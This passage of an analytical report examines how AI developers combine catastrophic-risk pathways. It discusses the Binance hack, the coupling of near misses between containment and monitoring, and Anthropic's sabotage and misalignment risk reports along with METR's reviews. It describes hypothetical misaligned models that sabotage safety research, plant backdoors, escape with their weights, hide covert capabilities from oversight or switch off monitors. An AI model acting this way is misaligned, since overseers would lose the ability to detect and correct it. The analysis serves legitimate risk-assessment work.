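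On October 20, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools on their way to those two further computers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that this was the only new part of the attack. Segal lists other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says "none of it required a model". *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers do use AI to research targets and deceive people. Both accounts can be right, since hackers may use AI even when they don't need it. It is unclear whether they could have reached the two computers without the AI tool.

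The wording of the cyberattack row in the invented example covers this event, because someone used a model to attack computer systems, but the evidence behind the row probably doesn't. Cyber teams measure how much a model helps an attacker who asks it for help, whereas this tool was useful because of the access it had. A model with no hacking skill might serve an intruder just as well if it had the same permissions. The theft row doesn't apply, since nobody needed to copy any weights, and the event wasn't sabotage by the model, which had no aims of its own. Both organisations may also overlook this kind of risk, because an AI developer may regard a customer's badly protected tool as the customer's problem, and the customer has no list of AI threats.

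The loss is more than six times the billion-dollar threshold in Senate Bill 53, but people directed the attack, and it fits none of the law's three routes well. Of these incidents, it is the closest to a catastrophe in size, but AI seems to have mattered least in it. Anyone who adds it to a total for AI risk first has to decide how much of a disaster an AI system must cause for the disaster to count.

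### What three incidents are evidence of

The incidents show that routes across threat models exist and that safeguards can fail from a shared cause. They also provide a modest test of the coverage of a developer's threat list. Mowshowitz argues that dealing with eight listed threats is reassuring only if the developer did not prepare for those eight in particular, just as a test is informative only if the student hasn't seen the questions. A later incident works like an unseen question, since the developer can check whether its list from the year before covered it.

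We can't estimate frequencies from these three incidents, because they were chosen for crossing threat models and the many that stayed inside one are left out. Someone also has to notice an incident before it can be reported. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own servers and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own agents. Without an outside victim, a failure may never be announced, and the classifier gap stayed hidden for eleven months partly because the records were missing. None of the three incidents was a catastrophe by the invented example's threshold of 1,000 deaths. Safeguards that fail together in a minor incident may not do so in a major one, when more people are watching, or may do so more often if an attacker picks the moment.

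### Estimating coupling from near misses

Near misses, where one safeguard failed and another held, are more common than disasters and could supply the coupling factors that the nuclear team mostly had to choose by judgement. The table is an invented record of 10,000 test runs, in which staff note for each run whether containment held and whether monitoring worked:

| Invented record | Monitoring worked | Monitoring failed | Total |
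|---|---|---|---|
| Containment held | 9,776 | 184 | 9,960 |
| Containment failed | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Monitoring failed in 2% of all runs, so if the two failures were independent, both safeguards would be expected to fail in 0.8 runs. They both failed in 16 runs, 20 times as many. When containment has failed, the chance that monitoring also fails is 16 in 40, or 40%, with a 95% upper bound of about 54% (own arithmetic). An analyst multiplying probabilities along a compound scenario would use 40% or the upper bound, instead of 2%, for monitoring failure.

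Estimating the coupling requires the whole table. If the developer knows only about the 24 containment failures that its monitoring caught, the coupling appears to be zero. If the public hears only about the 16 cases that got past both safeguards, the coupling appears to be 100%. Incident reports can be biased in either direction, and nobody can correct the bias without the missing cells.

To fill those cells, a developer first needs a denominator. Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs, about one in 47,000 (own arithmetic). A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked which period, models and kinds of test the number covered, and whether there were other incidents. The rate is hard to interpret until Anthropic answers.

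The developer also has to search for failures that set off no alarm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a sweep that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found a January incident only in August. It notes that legal duties to report begin when a company knows about an incident, which gives companies a reason not to look. Regular sweeps would help, as would drills in which staff plant a harmless violation and check whether the monitoring detects it. Only drills can fill the top row of the table, because there is otherwise nothing there for the monitoring to catch.

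Each report would have to record every safeguard involved, including those that held, and whether any failures had the same cause. Reports would also need a common rule for whether to count a sequence like OpenAI's as one event or four. Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026, so with the theft, about one known attempt in 58 succeeded (own arithmetic). But by the time Binance's staff caught the June malware and replaced the engineer's computer, the hackers had already learned about the development team. Counting such a breach as "stopped" would record the start of the theft as a successful defence.

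People must also be willing to report incidents. Segal points out that an employee who ran a malicious file during a job interview has to admit to looking for another job in order to report it, and suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log AI misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious cases to independent researchers.

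Even good records may cover too few incidents. To show with 95% confidence that monitoring fails in at most 10% of containment failures, a developer would need 29 containment failures in which monitoring worked every time. With three, it could show only that monitoring fails in at most 63% of containment failures (own arithmetic). Few developers will record 29 before they replace the model, so they would have to pool their records. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, which is about the number needed, but these would help only if each record showed whether monitoring had worked and if the companies had also searched for the cases it missed.

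## How published AI risk documents combine their pathways

Until companies keep and pool such records, they have to combine judgements instead of frequencies, as Anthropic has done in public several times. In October 2025 it gave a single verdict on sabotage, and by August 2026 it had published an equation for the total harm from misaligned models. These are models that act against their developer's intentions in ways a reasonable person would object to.

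### Many pathways and one verdict

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. It describes the risk that these models' own actions will contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In the full text, Anthropic (2025) assesses the pathways one at a time. For each, it judges how much reassurance comes from the models' general abilities, their general goals and habits, the company's chance of detecting and stopping the behaviour, and anything specific to that pathway.

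Every pathway judgement relies on the same evidence about abilities and goals, so a mistake about either would make all the judgements too optimistic at once. Anthropic considers this evidence strong against harm that requires a long, reliable, hidden effort, but weaker against harm from a single act. Pathways with weaker evidence dominate the sum. If eight pathways need a long hidden effort and have a probability of 0.01% each, and two need only one act and have 0.1% each, those two make up 71% of the total (own arithmetic). A single verdict on all ten would therefore depend mostly on the evidence for those two.

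The pilot report sets no end date for the outcome it assesses, because a model's act today may contribute to a catastrophe years later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applies the report's verdict to future models within a stated scope. If the verdict bounds the risk from each model separately, the total risk from four such models in a year could be up to four times that bound.

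### Four threats, each of them low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, extends the exercise from sabotage to four threat models and gives each a verdict:

| Threat model | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
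| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic writes in its summary that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". "Low" is the highest of the four grades, so this amounts to reporting the largest entry in the column. For exact probabilities, the largest entry is the lower Fréchet limit, which is the smallest possible combined probability.

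Anthropic also concludes that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test, which requires comparing the benefit with the total harm from all threats. Suppose a developer's models save 30 lives a year, while four threats carry 20, 15, 10 and 5 expected deaths a year. The benefit exceeds the harm from each threat, but not the 50 expected deaths from all four together (own arithmetic).

The four verdicts would be hard to add even if they were numbers, because Anthropic measures sabotage by how much it raises the chance of other catastrophes. In a footnote, it reasons that if AI models make a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage is about half the expected harm from the catastrophes. That assumes sabotage is already under way, so the result must still be multiplied by the chance that sabotage happens. In the invented example, the other three pathways add up to 0.8%.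 If sabotage raised that figure by half and happened in 2% of years, it would add 0.008 percentage points (own arithmetic). A weapons team that reported a true marginal probability would already have included its share of that increase. As with the stolen weights, the danger is that each team leaves the increase for the other to count.

The two weapons categories differ in both the weapon and the attacker. In the summary, the known-weapons category covers individuals and small groups with limited resources, while the novel-weapons category covers moderately resourced attackers, such as teams with expert support. A well-funded team that uses a known pathogen fits neither description. Anthropic might reasonably answer that such a team needs little help from AI, but that is a claim about probability and should be listed with the other probability estimates.

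Definitions can also change between reports. In February the sabotage threat included harm from innocent mistakes that a model makes in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's April update for Claude Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse from the threat model, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Honest mistakes don't obviously belong under automated research or weapons production either, so a catastrophe like the opened dam gates may have been covered in February but not in April. The April rating also shows that a single grade can cover a wide range of risk, since the risk rose but was still rated "very low".

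### Risk above what other companies add

For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices, and the risk its own systems add to what other companies' systems already pose. It calls the second marginal risk, a term unrelated to marginal probability.

Added risks do not obey the union bound, because their sum can be smaller than the total risk. Suppose five developers have similar models, and in 1% of years somebody causes a catastrophe that any of the five models would have made possible. If one model had not existed, the attacker would have used another, so each developer's added risk is zero and the sum is zero, although the total risk is 1%. If the attacker instead needed two particular models together, removing either would prevent the catastrophe, so each of those two developers would have an added risk of 1%, and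 the sum would be twice the total (own arithmetic).

A regulator therefore can't work out the industry's total risk from each company's added risk. The industry-wide figure is more useful for this, though it describes a world in which all companies behave like Anthropic.

### An equation for misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August is 186 pages long and covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent, and splits it into classes. In plain letters:

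total = C + U + E

C is harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of eight listed pathways. U is harm from natural misalignment by any other route. E is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineered. Two of the eight pathways concern models that hold back or undermine safety research. Two more, backdoors in code and poisoned training data, help future misaligned models. The other four are escape with the model's own weights, unauthorised operation inside the company, interference with research at other AI developers, and interference with decisions in major governments.

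Anthropic then divides C by the kind of misalignment, and writes each kind as a product of three factors: how likely it is to occur, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm left after mitigation. The report argues for verbal grades:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
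| Unknown, severe and present across many situations | Very unlikely | No separate grade | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm low (likelihood and harm together) | – | Likely |

Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, true by definition but of doubtful use because nobody knows how to measure the terms. They are still useful for seeing which terms matter. Suppose, as an invented case, that the three products are as follows, in expected deaths per year:

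- Known: 100% × 20 × 10% = 2
- Unknown, across many situations: 0.05% × 10,000 × 40% = 2
- Unknown, in certain contexts: 1% × 1,500 × 20% = 3

C is then 7. Suppose also that "very low" means fewer than 10 expected deaths a year and "low" means 10 to 100. C is very low, the grade that Anthropic's arguments support for the covered risk. Anthropic judges U and E to be low, so each lies between 10 and 100 on this scale, and the total lies between 27 and 207. C makes up about 3% to 26% of the total (own arithmetic).

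U and E make up most of the invented total but have the least support in the real report. Anthropic devotes about 36 pages to the claims behind C and about two to those covering U and E.

The same arithmetic applies to the overall rating. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it raised the rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But a total can't be smaller than any of its terms, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's "low" grade for the claim about engineered misalignment already sets a minimum of "low" for the whole. Unless Anthropic means that grade only as a ceiling, its own addition requires the higher rating even without an allowance for uncertainty, and such an allowance might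 have raised the rating further.

Verbal grades can be added if each has a known range. When each grade is ten times as wide as the one below, the sum of up to ten risks with the same grade is at most one grade higher. With C at 7, a developer who wants to keep the total within "low" on the invented scale has to show that U and E add up to less than 93, which is a stronger claim than each being below 100 (own arithmetic). Without ranges, readers can't tell whether three low risks add up to a low total.

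Expected harm also has to be converted into a probability before it can be compared with a ceiling on probability. Markov's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance of at least 1,000 deaths to the expected number of deaths divided by 1,000. An expected harm of 27 deaths a year therefore limits the chance of a catastrophe to 2.7%. To support the 0.2% in the sabotage row of the main example this way, the expected harm would have to be at most two deaths a year (own arithmetic). The limit can be far above the actual probability. For example, a 0.4% chance of exactly 10,000 deaths has an expected harm of 40 deaths, which gives a limit of 4%, ten times the actual chance.

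### Do the classes fit together?

As defined, the classes neither overlap nor leave gaps. Misalignment is natural or engineered, natural misalignment acts through a listed pathway or another route, and anything unknown is either widespread or limited to certain contexts. Anthropic sums over kinds of misalignment, so it counts a model that plants a backdoor and later uses it to escape only once, even though the model uses two of the eight pathways.

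The line between natural and engineered misalignment is less clear. Mowshowitz notes that people constantly try to influence AI systems through text on the internet, and that the definition leaves readers to recognise deliberate poisoning themselves. Anthropic's argument that engineered misalignment is a low risk is about capable backdoors that escape detection and the motives of anyone who would plant one. It doesn't apply well to a model that picks up a bad habit from thousands of half-serious web pages, and a team studying natural misalignment may also leave that case out.

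A single chain of events can also be counted in both C and E, or in neither. Suppose a current model, misaligned by accident, poisons the training data of its successor. The resulting harm comes through one of the eight pathways, so it belongs in C. But an AI caused the successor's misalignment on purpose, which makes it engineered, so a later report on the successor could count the same harm in E. The harm is counted in neither if the first report leaves the successor's behaviour to the next one, and the next one excludes it on the grounds that nobody had a motive to engineer anything.

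Harm that requires two kinds of misalignment at once also has no clear place in the sum. For example, an agent known to work around restrictions might switch off a monitor for convenience, and a second agent with a rare, undiscovered flaw might then copy the weights. If the team assumed the monitor was running when it estimated mitigation for the second agent, and treated the first agent's habit as a nuisance, both terms are too low.

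The product of the three factors is exact only if the last factor is the share of the *harm* that mitigation fails to prevent, and it is easy to estimate the share of *incidents* instead. Suppose a kind of misalignment produces ten incidents. Staff stop nine that would each have killed one person, but nobody notices the tenth in time, and it kills 91. Mitigation failed in 10% of incidents, and 10% of the 100 lives at stake is 10, but the true loss is 91 (own arithmetic). A model capable enough to cause great harm may also be good at hiding it, in which case using the share of incidents would underestimate the harm.

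Mowshowitz raises a related objection to the claim that mitigation is "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment present across many situations. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, and a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it has not found. The factor therefore has to be conditional on the misalignment being there, rather than averaged over the company's ordinary experience, in which monitoring usually works.

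### One claim that supports the others

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. This claim supports the terms in the sum but isn't one itself, because several arguments conclude that something is probably absent when no sign of it has been seen, and they work only if models can't hide the signs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic also lists that possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

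The conditional-bound inequality can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the 0.2% for sabotage in the main example holds if the models lack covert capabilities, there is a 5% chance that they have them, and the annual risk is 5% if they do. The probability is then 95% × 0.2% + 5% × 5%, or 0.44%, and more than half of it comes from the case where the models have covert capabilities (own arithmetic). Anthropic's equation has no separate term for that case, so a reader has to carry it over from the section on limitations.

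Anthropic's case that unknown, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" also depends on whether its four reasons are independent. Anthropic words each one more weakly than the conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits, each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and the details of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each one cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of five, starting from even odds, four independent reasons give odds of 1 to 625, or 0.16%. If all four depend on the models being unable to hide misalignment, and so count as one reason, the odds are 1 to 5, or 17% (own arithmetic).

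The real case lies somewhere in between. The evidence from earlier models clearly depends on the first claim, since a hidden problem in those models would have left the same record. The alignment assessment has its own weakness. Anthropic had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the draft. According to The Next Web, the model noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data. It also found one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Approval from a model of the same family adds little assurance, but its objections still count.

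Dependence also matters in Anthropic's argument about mitigation, which relies on a high chance of *at least one* detection. The company argues that a model bent on harm would make many attempts, many of them on monitored systems, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. If each of 20 attempts has a 20% chance of detection and detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 98.8%. If a single blind spot hides either all of the attempts or none, the chance is only 20%, the lower Fréchet limit (own arithmetic). Mowshowitz doubts the argument because Anthropic found three hacking incidents in its own test runs only after OpenAI's troubles led it to search the records.

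### What the outside reviewers accepted

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since the pilot, and has mostly agreed with the grades while disputing the reasons for them. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted the grade of "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the fact that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence has the unusual advantage of covering every route to catastrophe at once, including routes that nobody has listed. But it gives no useful direct bound on catastrophe, because five weeks without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 31 a year (own arithmetic). The evidence is informative only if smaller warning signs would probably have come before a catastrophe.

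METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. An objection like this doesn't establish how large the risk is, but it means the rating can't be used when adding up risk across pathways.

The October 2026 review is the most directly relevant to the equation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Their best guess is that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

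Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the grade but disagree about the factors. Anthropic gets a small product from several fairly small factors, while METR gets it mostly from low expected harm if misalignment occurs. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the invented example, if the share of harm that escapes mitigation is twice what the team assumed, all three products double and C rises from 7 to 14, which moves it from "very low" to "low". If the next model can do ten times as much damage, C rises from 7 to 70 with no change in alignment or monitoring, because the current model's limited abilities were keeping every term low (own arithmetic).

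Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. A "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models would often receive it too. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the method rates every safe model and 60% of dangerous ones "low". After a "low" rating, that chance is still 13% (own arithmetic).

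METR had far more access when it reviewed the August report's treatment of automated research than when it reviewed the misalignment section. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. However, it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it thinks the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Risk can be low even after the threshold is crossed, because the threshold measures capability, not the probability of harm. Crossing it adds nothing directly to the summed probability, but it is a sign to the developer that the probability for this pathway is about to rise.

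Mowshowitz makes the strongest objection to the coverage condition, which Anthropic states as its seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". In his reading, the arguments tend to show that the clearest form of a danger is unlikely and then conclude that the danger as a whole is unlikely.

METR's two reviews of the August report each cover one section, so the outside scrutiny is divided by threat, as the report is. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can order an external review of the whole report, but it had not done so when the report came out.

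### A total across the threats

Anthropic's equation covers only misalignment. It has no term for a terrorist who uses an obedient model, or for a shift in the balance of power between countries that automate their research. The three August threat models also use different measures. The misalignment section deals with expected harm, the weapons section with how much a model helps attackers, and the research section with how fast AI accelerates progress. Adding them would require a common outcome and time period.

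The list of threats omits cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them anyway. The argument is weak because it considers cyberattacks in isolation. The outbreak and the closed hospitals were catastrophic only together, and a rule that screens each threat separately will drop the second threat in such a pair.

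Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons between its two reports, from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. The threshold triggers safeguards, so changing it does not alter any probability. But if the weapons team also used it to define the weapons pathway, the list would leave out attacks by skilled people whom a model only speeds up.

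Automated research affects the other rows too. A developer that works twice as fast may train twice as many models a year, each with its own chance of a hidden flaw. If the sabotage bound is 0.1% for each new model, two models a year give the 0.2% in the invented example and four give 0.4% (own arithmetic). The acceleration then adds to the total through the sabotage row, even if nobody can name a catastrophe it causes directly.

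The European Commission's code of practice goes further than the reports in one respect. Companies that sign it must decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as whether each identified systemic risk is, and must include a safety margin when they decide. Judging each risk to be low does not by itself meet this requirement. The code gives no formula for combining the separate judgements into an overall one, so each company has to choose its own method.

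The table compares how Anthropic's three main documents handle the combining step:

| Document | Total stated | Overlap | Routes outside the list | Dependence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | One verdict on sabotage | No numerical sum, so no double counting | Focus on use inside Anthropic or a major government | The same evidence on abilities and goals supports every pathway | Strong for long hidden plans, weaker for single acts |
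| Anthropic, February 2026 | Four verdicts, summarised as low for each | Sabotage acts partly by making other catastrophes likelier | A section on other sabotage pathways; the threats are a selection | Sabotage treated as a multiplier on other threats | One verbal grade per threat |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | A sum of expected harm for misalignment, with separate treatment of research and weapons | Classes defined so that they do not overlap | A residual term, judged low without a number | One claim supports many others, outside the equation | Misalignment rating raised one grade for uncertainty |
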